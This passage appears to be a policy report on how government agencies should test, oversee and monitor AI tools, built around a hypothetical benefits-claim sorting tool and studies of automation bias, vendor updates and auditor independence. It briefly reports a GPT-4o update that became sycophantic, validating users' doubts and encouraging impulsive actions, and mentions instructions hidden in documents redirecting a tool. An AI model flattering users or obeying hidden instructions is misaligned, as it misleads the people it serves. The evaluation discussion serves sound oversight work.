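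The agency can estimate how many weaknesses a team has missed. It can have someone plant 10 weaknesses in a copy of the product, and if the team finds only 6, the team has probably overlooked some real ones too. Or the agency can hire two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses, so there would be about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about 4. The number missed is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

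Testing can't show that nobody will ever trick the tool, so the agency should also limit what a successful attack could do. If the tool can only sort claims and can't approve payments, instructions hidden in a document could put a claim in the wrong queue but couldn't send anyone money. A tester can check this limit by logging in with the tool's account and trying to approve a payment.

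## Evidence from observing the people who use it

A tester can confirm by experiment that the benefits tool can't approve a payment, but that doesn't show how well officials decide the claims. To assess training, human oversight, appeals and feedback, a tester has to watch people doing them or examine what they did.

Two offices could run the same version of the tool and have very different oversight. In one, the screen shows the claimant's payslip next to the tool's reasoning, and officials have 15 minutes for each claim. In the other, officials see a red "likely ineligible" label and have four minutes. They can agree with the label in one click, but to disagree they must write a paragraph explaining why. The software makes the same errors in both offices, but officials in the second would probably leave more of them uncorrected.

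### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in a well-known 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer and gave them a suggested grade for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

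| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI, so the figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

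A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), had 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme assess 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

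The readers may have become less willing to call a woman back in the second round, which would explain part of both changes. The researchers called this a pilot study and urged caution about it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Still, the result suggests that people may be wrongly reassured when a tool flags nothing. For example, an official may question a wrong label on a benefit claim but never look for a document that the tool overlooked.

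Bias against a group is even harder to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals made decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, regardless of which AI gave it. Each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, so reviewing cases one by one is a poor way to find discrimination.

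People can also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they rarely changed their own ratings. If officials behave the same way, asking them whether they spotted a problem will overstate how many decisions they correct.

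### Where people and AI did well together

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are usually rulings against people who never responded. Its attorneys have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the case file.

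In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The largest gains were on requirements that required a lot of searching through documents. The students had more time than court staff, who have four minutes a case, so the trial doesn't show how the assistant would perform under that time pressure. Average accuracy also rises if people simply copy a good tool, so the accuracy gain alone is weak evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

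The same distinction helps reconcile the mammography results, because AI can improve the average result while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong. In another study, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

Expertise and motivation probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do realistic tasks, while many of the nine paid online workers to make judgments they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public. But the British readers were experts with a median of 14 years'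 experience, so an agency can't assume that hiring experienced people solves the problem.

More time may not solve it either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the existing evidence on time pressure as mixed.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard unless they have evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for this oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect.

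Green's second, more serious claim is that an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend if officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. That official may have had little chance to prevent the harm, since overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green put it in remarks quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

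One reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. If officials catch 44% of a tool's errors, the claimants affected by those errors are better off than if the tool had decided alone. This is true if the agency would use the tool anyway. But Green worries that the promise of oversight is what gets the tool approved. If so, the right comparison is with not using the tool.

Another reply is that some people do catch errors. Green acknowledges evidence of this from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff were more likely to depart from a risk score when the software had miscalculated it. The Los Angeles trial also gives some reason to think that good design helps. These results suggest that oversight can work, but they don't show that it works in any particular office.

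Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before adoption. OMB requires only that oversight be "suitable" for the use. An agency could voluntarily meet Green's demand for evidence by having a tester measure how well its own officials perform with the tool, although this would not show whether using the tool is justified.

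### Simulated work and planted errors

The most direct method is to give officials a queue of claims that includes some tool outputs the tester knows are wrong. The officials should work in a separate copy of the claims system, with the usual screens, targets and interruptions. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for testing tools that handle patients' messages, because early tests inside live medical records could endanger data and patients.

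Suppose 20 officials each process 200 claims at four minutes a claim, or about 13 hours of work each. Each queue contains 10 valid claims that the tool has labelled "likely ineligible". Where possible, the tester uses mistakes that the tool made in the product test, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The tester should also include omissions, such as a payslip missing from the tool's output. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that AI reviewers together missed seven, all omissions. The study of British readers gives some reason to suspect that people share this weakness, though they may not.

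The officials catch 130 of the 200 planted errors, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 71%. If the agency set a pass mark of 80% beforehand, its oversight falls clearly short of it.

That interval treats the 200 errors as independent, but a careless official will tend to miss several. If the results for errors shown to the same official have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 errors provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 55% to 73%. Adding officials would narrow it more than showing the same officials more errors.

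If the tool wrongly flags 1,000 valid claims a year and officials catch 65% of these errors, about 350 claimants would still get a wrong decision, or between 270 and 450 using the wider interval. This estimate assumes that officials see every flagged claim. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If the tool automatically sends letters asking for more evidence, even an excellent reviewer can't stop the ones that shouldn't go out.

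The tester needs two other figures to interpret the 65%. The first is how often officials overturn correct labels, since an official who rejected every label would catch all the errors. The second is how well similar officials decide the same claims without seeing the labels. If they get 85% right, the labels are making officials worse on these claims, even if the tool helps with the rest. For all three figures, the tester should count officials' recorded decisions, not the doubts they mention.

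A measured catch rate is also useful because plans for AI often assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in food assistance payments. Its main scenario assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. With ordinary review alongside the AI, 27 jurisdictions reach the target error rate if reviewers correct all of these errors, but only 24 do if they correct 60%.

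The same sessions can test whether training helps officials catch errors. The agency could randomly assign half of its officials to take the course this month and the rest next month, then test everyone in between. If both groups catch about 65% of the errors, the course has probably made little difference. A repeat test six months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

### When staff know they are being tested

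Officials who know a tester is watching will probably read more carefully than usual, so 65% may be better than their normal performance. But they might do worse than usual, because the copy of the system is unfamiliar or because no real claimant will suffer if they rush.

The mix of cases can also change how officials behave. Serious errors affect 1% of claims in normal use but 5% in this test, and officials who keep finding mistakes may become suspicious of every label. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar concern that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when more of their cases than usual are cancers. A test with 200 errors at the true 1% rate would need 20,000 claims, which is usually too many.

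The tester can check how realistic the session was by comparing it with the agency's logs of ordinary work. If officials normally spend three minutes on a claim but spent nine in the session, or overturned labels four times as often, the result is weak evidence of how they work on a normal day.

Another option is to have experts review closed cases, because the officials who decided them didn't know anyone would check. Worledge and colleagues did this for 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted. At least three trained law students assessed each case separately, taking about 14 minutes each time. The researchers found that 4% of the judgments should never have been granted and another 10% should have been for less money. Those mistakes happened without the AI assistant, so oversight of AI should be compared with what people achieved before it.

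Closed cases contain few examples of any rare AI error, though. If the AI makes a serious error in 1% of claims, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 such errors, too few to measure precisely how often users catch them.

### Limits on planting errors in live cases

An agency could get more realistic results by planting errors in the live queue, but it should not do this with a real person's claim. If the official misses the error, a family could lose its income, and even a caught error could delay payment. The Privacy Act also requires agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate enough to be fair, and deliberately adding a false entry is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

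Fictional claimants avoid most of this harm. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then display a notice to the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. A benefits agency would need to block payments to its fictional claimants, keep them out of its statistics and make sure fraud investigators don't pursue them. Its lawyers should approve the test in writing beforehand, since knowingly submitting a false claim to the government can be a crime.

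Fictional claims also take up time that officials would otherwise spend on real people, so 40 a month may be reasonable, but 4,000 would not be.

The agency should tell staff that such tests will happen during the year, but not when or in which claims. It should also agree with them, and with their union if they have one, on how managers may use the results. If officials fear punishment for each missed error, they may reject correct labels to be safe, and the results would then reflect that fear rather than how they normally check labels.

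### Test appeals and interviews

Testers can also use fictional cases to check whether an appeals process works. A tester might create 40 rejected claimants, 20 of them wrongly rejected, and file an appeal for each. Some would use the website, while others would phone, send a letter or ask for an interpreter. The tester would record how long each appeal takes, whether the reviewer reaches the right answer, and whether the agency's systems then apply the decision.

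If reviewers reverse all 20 wrong rejections, the tester can say with 95% confidence that they would reverse more than 86% of similar cases (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The tester includes the 20 correct rejections to catch reviewers who approve every appeal. The test shows whether staff carry out the appeal process and whether it has the intended effect, which are two of the four questions a tester can ask about any practice. It also works when an agency's inventory does not cover appeals, because the tester starts by trying to find the process as a claimant would.

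A professional tester knows what to look for and isn't worried about rent, so test appeals will miss some obstacles that real claimants face. OMB says that a remedy process should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people, and the tester has to talk to claimants to find out whether a given process does.

The tester should choose interviewees at random from everyone whose claim was rejected, because people who complained had already found out how to. The tester can ask whether they knew that software had read their claim, why they thought it was rejected, and whether they tried to appeal but gave up, for example after two hours on hold, since appeals files don't include people who gave up that early.

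Interviews are better at finding problems than at measuring them. If 60 of 600 people agree to talk and 15 say the same letter confused them, the agency has good reason to rewrite it, but it can't conclude that the letter confused a quarter of all claimants. The agency should also plan ahead, because asking 10 or more members of the public the same questions usually requires OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even when a contractor conducts the interviews.

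To check how an agency handles user feedback, the tester can trace real comments through it. The tester might take 30 comments from the past year, find out who read each one and ask what they decided. The agency doesn't have to adopt every suggestion, but if 12 people reported that the tool misreads handwritten payslips and nobody told the product lead, the feedback process isn't working.

### A required review without the staff to do it

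Human oversight can also fail because nobody has time for it. Rojas, the Agriculture Department official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". His department had lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to an analysis in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). Will reported that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework and had analysed its networks.

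Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposing view at the same October 2026 event. Phogat favours keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Phogat and Rojas were speaking mainly about IT and security, so their remarks don't show how carefully any agency reviews benefit claims. Phogat may be right that people should stay responsible, and Rojas may also be right that his department lacks the people to check everything. The danger is that an agency accepts both points and keeps holding people responsible while losing the staff it needs to do the checking.

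A tester can look for this with arithmetic. Suppose the benefits agency's policy requires an official to read the whole file before rejecting a claim in the "likely ineligible" queue. The queue receives 20,000 claims a year and each file takes 15 minutes to read, so the reading takes 5,000 hours. Two officials who each work 1,700 hours a year have only about 10 minutes per claim, and if one leaves, the other has about five minutes. The policy and the training records would look the same, but the remaining official couldn't follow the policy even by working on nothing else.

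Under OMB's rules, some AI tools can act without a person's prior approval, such as a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, but the agency still has to work out suitable oversight. A benefit claim can wait for an official to read it. If an agency can't provide the oversight that a high-impact use requires, it has to find more staff, send fewer claims through the tool, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

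## Evidence after deployment, and what a failed test changes

A benefits agency that has enough officials to read every file in March may not have enough in September, and the tool may also have changed by then. A finding that the tool makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of claims applies only to the version, settings and mix of claims that the tester used.

### What can change after a test

The vendor can replace the model, rewrite its instructions, or change a setting such as how long it reasons. The data the tool relies on can change too. Suppose the tool looks up claimants' earnings in a state database, and the state switches from monthly to quarterly figures. If the tool still reads them as monthly, everyone with a steady job appears to earn three times their real income, and the tool puts many valid claims in the "likely ineligible" queue.

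The mix of claims can raise the error rate even if the tool and its data stay the same. Say the tool makes serious errors on 5% of claims from self-employed people and 0.5% of all others. If self-employed people make 5% of claims, the overall rate is

0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.7%

This is within the agency's 1% limit. If a recession pushes their share up to 20%, the rate rises to 1.4%, and the tool fails even though it handles each type of claim as well as before. GAO calls a decline in reliability over time "model drift", which can be misleading because the model may not have changed.

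Staff also change how they use a tool. Officials who checked every label in the first month may stop after a long run of correct ones. A manager might start using the "likely ineligible" queue to pick people for fraud investigations, a use the tester never examined.

### Two updates that vendors had to undo

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had got worse. It traced the problems to three changes, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the tool kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction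 to keep answers short, which made the tool's code worse. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April.

None of the changes altered the model. Customers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models were unaffected, so a tester who checked only the model would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. The instruction to be brief passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic saw a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation.

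A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. For example, it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

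OpenAI had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. This is a problem for agencies that rely on clauses like GSA's, which require vendors to report changes that materially degrade performance, because vendors can't report degradation they haven't noticed.

In both cases, user feedback helped reveal the problem. Claimants would be a much weaker source of warnings about the benefits tool because they never see its output.

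### Monitoring that a contract can supply

OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires AI contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate a product regularly, for example every quarter. It only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version and restore the old version if the new one falls short, so an agency that wants either protection has to write it into the contract.

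The simplest form of monitoring is to keep a fixed set of claims with known answers and rerun the tool on them after each update. Suppose the old version made serious errors on 8 of 1,000 claims and the new one makes them on 14. The new version fixed 3 of the old errors and introduced 9 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so the totals don't prove that the tool has got worse. But the tester can read the 9 claims that the new version got wrong and the old one didn't. If all of them contain handwritten payslips, the update has probably damaged the tool's ability to read handwriting.

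The tester should also rerun the set every week or so, even when the vendor hasn't announced a change. If far more answers differ between runs than usual, the product has probably changed. These runs should use the same screens and steps as officials do. A tester who always started a fresh session would have missed the Claude Code bug, so some runs should imitate an official who opens a claim, goes to lunch and comes back to it.

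A fixed test set gradually goes out of date, so the tester also needs to audit live decisions. Auditors will find more serious errors per claim if they sample mostly from the "likely ineligible" queue. If that queue receives 20,000 claims a year, including 1,000 valid claims that the tool wrongly flagged, about five in every 100 claims there will be serious errors, compared with one in every 100 claims overall. Each month, two experienced officials could independently decide 100 claims from that queue and 50 from the others, without knowing which queue each claim came from. The tester then compares their answers with the tool's label and the final decision of the official who handled the claim, to see which of the tool's errors that official corrected.

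Error and complaint logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but the number of complaints is hard to interpret. For example, reports of patient safety events rose after VA hospitals adopted a new electronic health record system. According to Will (2026), in *VA secretary*, VA attributed the rise to closer surveillance and a strong culture of reporting, and said the volume of reports alone did not correspond with an increase in harm. A nurses' organisation had pointed out in September that reports peaked at three times the earlier level and stayed up to 1.7 times as high through 24 months. Better reporting and more harm could both produce these figures. To tell them apart, a tester could have clinicians rate the severity of a random sample of reports from before and after the change, with the dates removed.

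The contract should say in advance what will lead to more testing. For the benefits tool, the triggers might be these:

| What happens | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new model, instruction or setting | Reruns the fixed set before officials use the new version |
| Answers to the fixed set change without an announced update | Asks the vendor what changed and audits recent claims |
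| One group's share of claims doubles, or the agency changes its form | Draws a new sample that reflects the change |
| Officials overturn labels half as often as before | Repeats the test with planted errors |
| Audits find more errors than the agreed limit | Reports to the official who can suspend the tool |

### Errors that nobody learns about

Monitoring is weakest when the agency never learns the right answer. As with the hiring tool, appeals reveal only a few of the wrong refusals. If officials wrongly refuse 350 claimants whom the tool flagged and only 30 win an appeal, an agency that measures the tool against its own final decisions would count the other 320 as correct flags.

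The agency is more likely to discover wrong approvals than wrong refusals. Tax records may show, for example, that an approved claimant earned too much. If the agency adjusts the tool using only the errors it knows about, it will tend to make the tool stricter and refuse more people who qualify.

Auditing refusals helps, but the file may not contain the evidence that would show a refusal was wrong. A claimant who couldn't get a payslip from a former employer may have given up. The tester could contact a random sample of refused claimants and help them complete their claims. This is slow but might be the only way to find such cases. The agency could also have officials decide a random 500 claims a month without the tool. If they refuse 15% of these and officials using the tool refuse 18% of the rest, the tool is probably causing extra refusals, and the tester can examine whether those are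 justified.

The Department of Homeland Security's reporting on its Automated Targeting System, which picks out travellers and cargo that may be threats, has the same gap. Ho and colleagues found that the department reported being "over target" on every performance measure. The measures included the system's uptime, the value of narcotics seized and the number of travellers denied boarding, but none covered accuracy or false positives. If the system wrongly flagged a traveller, who then missed a flight as a result, the figure for travellers denied boarding would have improved.

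### The argument for continuing evaluation

Ho, Martin and Tagal argue more broadly in *The Law of Evaluation* that agencies should evaluate AI throughout its use, and that existing law already authorizes them to do so. A 1993 law on government performance requires agencies to set goals and measure results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires plans for evaluating programs, and procurement rules let agencies check the quality of what they buy. OMB's AI memoranda are more specific, but a new administration can rescind them, while only Congress can repeal a statute.

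Their clearest evidence about what evaluation can add is a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for staff who handle benefits in Colorado. The staff liked the tool, and results looked better than in the past. But when the researchers compared these staff with a control group working at the same time, they found that the tool had not saved any time. The trial strongly supports using control groups. It supports continuing evaluation less directly, since one good trial was enough to show that the tool didn't deliver the expected savings.

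The evidence that agencies neglect evaluation is more extensive. Homeland Security reported 26 "rights-impacting" uses of AI in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. Plans from seven other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Justice Department, don't mention evaluating AI either. The agencies may still have tested their AI outside these plans.

Some agencies treated the 1993 law as a paperwork exercise and set goals they knew they could meet, which suggests that having a law isn't enough. The article acknowledges this but calls the laws "scaffolding" that works if agencies measure specific outcomes, give evaluators independent access and impose consequences for failure. That seems right, but those conditions are hard to meet, and the statutes have been in place for years without producing them.

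Cost is a large part of the reason. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of program budgets for evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Act. The Treasury Department has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluation specialists. Ho and colleagues also cite GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences as a model because its small central team completed more than 120 evaluations, but the office no longer exists.

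To limit costs, they propose matching the effort to the risk. Every AI project would report basic performance measures, vendors would be responsible for much of the quality checking, and agencies would save randomised trials for high-stakes uses. The workload for a single tool can be fairly modest. If two officials each spent 20 minutes on every claim, the monthly audit of 150 claims would take about 1,200 hours a year, or roughly 70% of one official's time. Rerunning the fixed set takes little work because the tester already has the answers. An agency with 90 high-impact uses would need the equivalent of more than 60 officials to audit all of them this way, so it would have to reserve monthly audits for the riskiest.

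### How FedRAMP monitors cloud services

The federal government already runs large-scale continuing checks in cloud security. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for agencies, introduced new rules in 2026. Providers must submit quarterly reports, give notice of significant changes, and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also requires them to look for vulnerabilities "systematically, persistently, and promptly".

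FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* explains that agencies share the information providers supply but make their own decisions about risk. AI vendors could similarly send a single report on each update to every agency that uses the product.

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules become mandatory for providers on 7 December 2026. Providers that need more time can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about it. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still doesn't comply. An agency could write a similar rule into an AI contract, giving the vendor 90 days to fix a serious fault and suspending the product if the vendor doesn't.

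Other parts of the FedRAMP model suit AI less well. A security hole in a cloud service often endangers every customer, and scanning software can find many known holes automatically. The benefits tool's error rate depends on each agency's claims, and nobody can tell that a claim is in the wrong queue without working out which queue is right. A cloud service could therefore meet every FedRAMP rule while the tool running on it wrongly flags thousands of people.

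FedRAMP has also stopped asking providers to request approval for significant changes and now has them notify customers instead. This makes sense for security, because waiting for approval can leave a vulnerability unfixed. But when a tool sorts benefit claims, the agency will usually want to test a new version before officials rely on it.

### Who acts on a failed test

A tester can report that the benefits tool's error rate has risen to 1.4%, but only the agency can decide how to respond. Under M-25-21, the agency must respond to harm it finds through monitoring with "appropriate mitigations", but the memorandum sets no maximum error rate. An agency could do all the required testing and monitoring, learn that the tool's error rate exceeds its own 1% limit, and keep using the tool.

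The agency can ask the vendor to repair the tool, although it has little leverage if the contract doesn't set a standard. Officials on the Pentagon's Maven program told GAO that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables because the early contracts lacked clear requirements. They are adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Going back to an earlier version is quicker than a repair, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. Here the cause was the growing number of self-employed claimants, so the old version would fail too.

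A restriction would work better in this case. If the agency sends claims from self-employed people straight to officials without a label, the tool's error rate on the remaining claims is 0.5%. But handling the 20,000 claims from self-employed people, at 15 minutes each, would require about three full-time officials. If the agency doesn't have them, it may have to suspend the sorting feature and accept longer waits for everyone.

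A waiver like the Energy Department's would not solve the problem, because it has no effect on how many valid claims the tool flags.

The remaining option is for an official to accept the risk. This can be reasonable for a short time if suspending the tool would delay thousands of payments. The official should record that the tool is now likely to flag about 1,400 valid claims a year instead of the 1,000 the agency had allowed, explain why that is better than the alternatives, and set a date to review the decision. Before the first test, the agency should decide who has the authority to suspend the tool, and a product lead who has just spent two years introducing it is a poor choice.

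Whichever option the agency picks, it still has to address the harm the faulty tool has already done to people. If each case file records the product version and the tool's label, staff can find the refusals that may be wrong and reopen them without waiting for appeals.

### The VA health record system

Sometimes the buyer knows about a defect before signing the contract. VA agreed in 2018 to buy its electronic health record system from Cerner, which Oracle now owns, in a deal originally worth $10 billion. Section 508, a federal law, requires agencies' technology to be accessible to people with disabilities. Will reports that VA Secretary Doug Collins wrote in a letter that VA "was aware at the time of acquisition" that the product did not fully comply with the law. A House committee released the letter on 24 November 2026.

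Collins's reason for the choice was that the Defense Department used the same core system, so buying it would make it easier to continue patients' care when they left the military. That is a real benefit, and the law allows some exceptions. VA argued in court that two applied, but in July 2025 Judge John Bates found that VA's 2017 justification for the purchase had not shown that either did. He did not decide whether they apply, leaving that for later in the case, which has a settlement conference on 18 December.

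VA already knew before the purchase that the product fell short, but a better test could have shown which tasks a blind employee would be unable to do with a screen reader. VA could have used that list to set deadlines for repairs. According to the lawsuit, VA's contract required compliance with Section 508, but Bates wrote that "VA cannot use a contract to hide from its statutory obligations." Eight years after the deal, VA is still fixing accessibility problems, at no extra charge under the contract, while Oracle redesigns the screens.

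Bates treated buying the system and rolling it out as separate choices, both VA's to make. An agency buying AI can use that distinction. If it has to buy a product with a known defect, it can require the product to pass a specific test before each new office starts using it, and withhold part of the payment until the product passes.

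## Who pays the tester and what the tester may see

A vendor whose payment depends on a test would benefit from a lenient tester. Its ability to get one depends partly on who chooses and pays the tester. Some of the best evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat trial

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 randomly chosen plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

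- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly double what plants usually paid, and high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

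Under the old system, many audits were close to worthless. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

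Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for it.

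The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Back-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Even the full package did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while back-checks placed only 14% there.

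### What an agency contract has in common with the trial

When an agency hires a tester, the vendor neither chooses nor pays the tester, and the agency can agree to a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. Both features resemble those of the new arrangement in Gujarat, and they are an advantage over evidence such as SOC 2 reports, which vendors commission themselves.

However, the agency has a stake in the result, unlike the researchers who ran the central fund. The office that wants the benefits tool running may write the statement of work, pick the tester and decide whether to hire it again. A tester who depends on that office for future work has a reason to please it, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the plants. Having the chief AI officer choose the tester would help, though that official also has to promote AI. Another agency would have less of a stake in the result,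 but it would know less about benefit claims.

M-25-21 doesn't provide for random assignment or back-checks, but an agency could add both. It might approve four testers in advance and draw one at random for each product. A second tester could then take a random 200 of the first tester's 1,000 claims, work out the right answers independently and compare them with the first tester's results. If the first tester had missed or hidden 10 serious errors among the 1,000 claims, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one.

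The agency should also check that the fee covers the work. If the tester has to supply the experts who decide the right answers for 1,000 claims, those experts will need about 670 hours. A bid of $20,000 for the whole test would pay them less than $30 an hour even if all of it went to them, so the agency should ask what work the bidder plans to skip.

Paying testers for accuracy is harder to copy in AI testing because two experienced officials can honestly disagree about a claim, whereas two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings. An agency could instead stop using a tester whose errors it can't attribute to honest disagreement.

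Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad results. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants at least once. An honest report is much less useful if the agency receiving it will keep using the tool whatever the tester finds.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for contractors

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main set of rules for government purchasing. The FAR's *Providing evaluation services* (2026) bars agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective. Because the rule refers to offers, it clearly applies to a tester who compares hiring tools before a purchase, but less clearly to one who tests a tool the agency already owns.

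GAO also rules on disputes over contract awards, and its decisions distinguish three kinds of conflict, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. For an AI tester, they might look like this:

- Unequal access to information: the tester sees a vendor's confidential designs, then competes against that vendor for the next contract.
- Impaired objectivity: the tester also earns consulting fees from the vendor, or helped to build the product.
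- Biased ground rules: the tester writes the requirements for a new tool, then bids to supply it.

The FAR's section on these conflicts implies the three categories but doesn't name them. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would have added them to the definition. A later overhaul of the FAR omitted that change, although the council responsible for the FAR plans to issue a policy eventually, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. In the meantime, an agency can describe the conflicts in its own contract and require the tester to disclose them before work begins.

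These categories concern companies, but individual testers can have conflicts of interest too. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has published an independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating a much better-paid job with the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman also says the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

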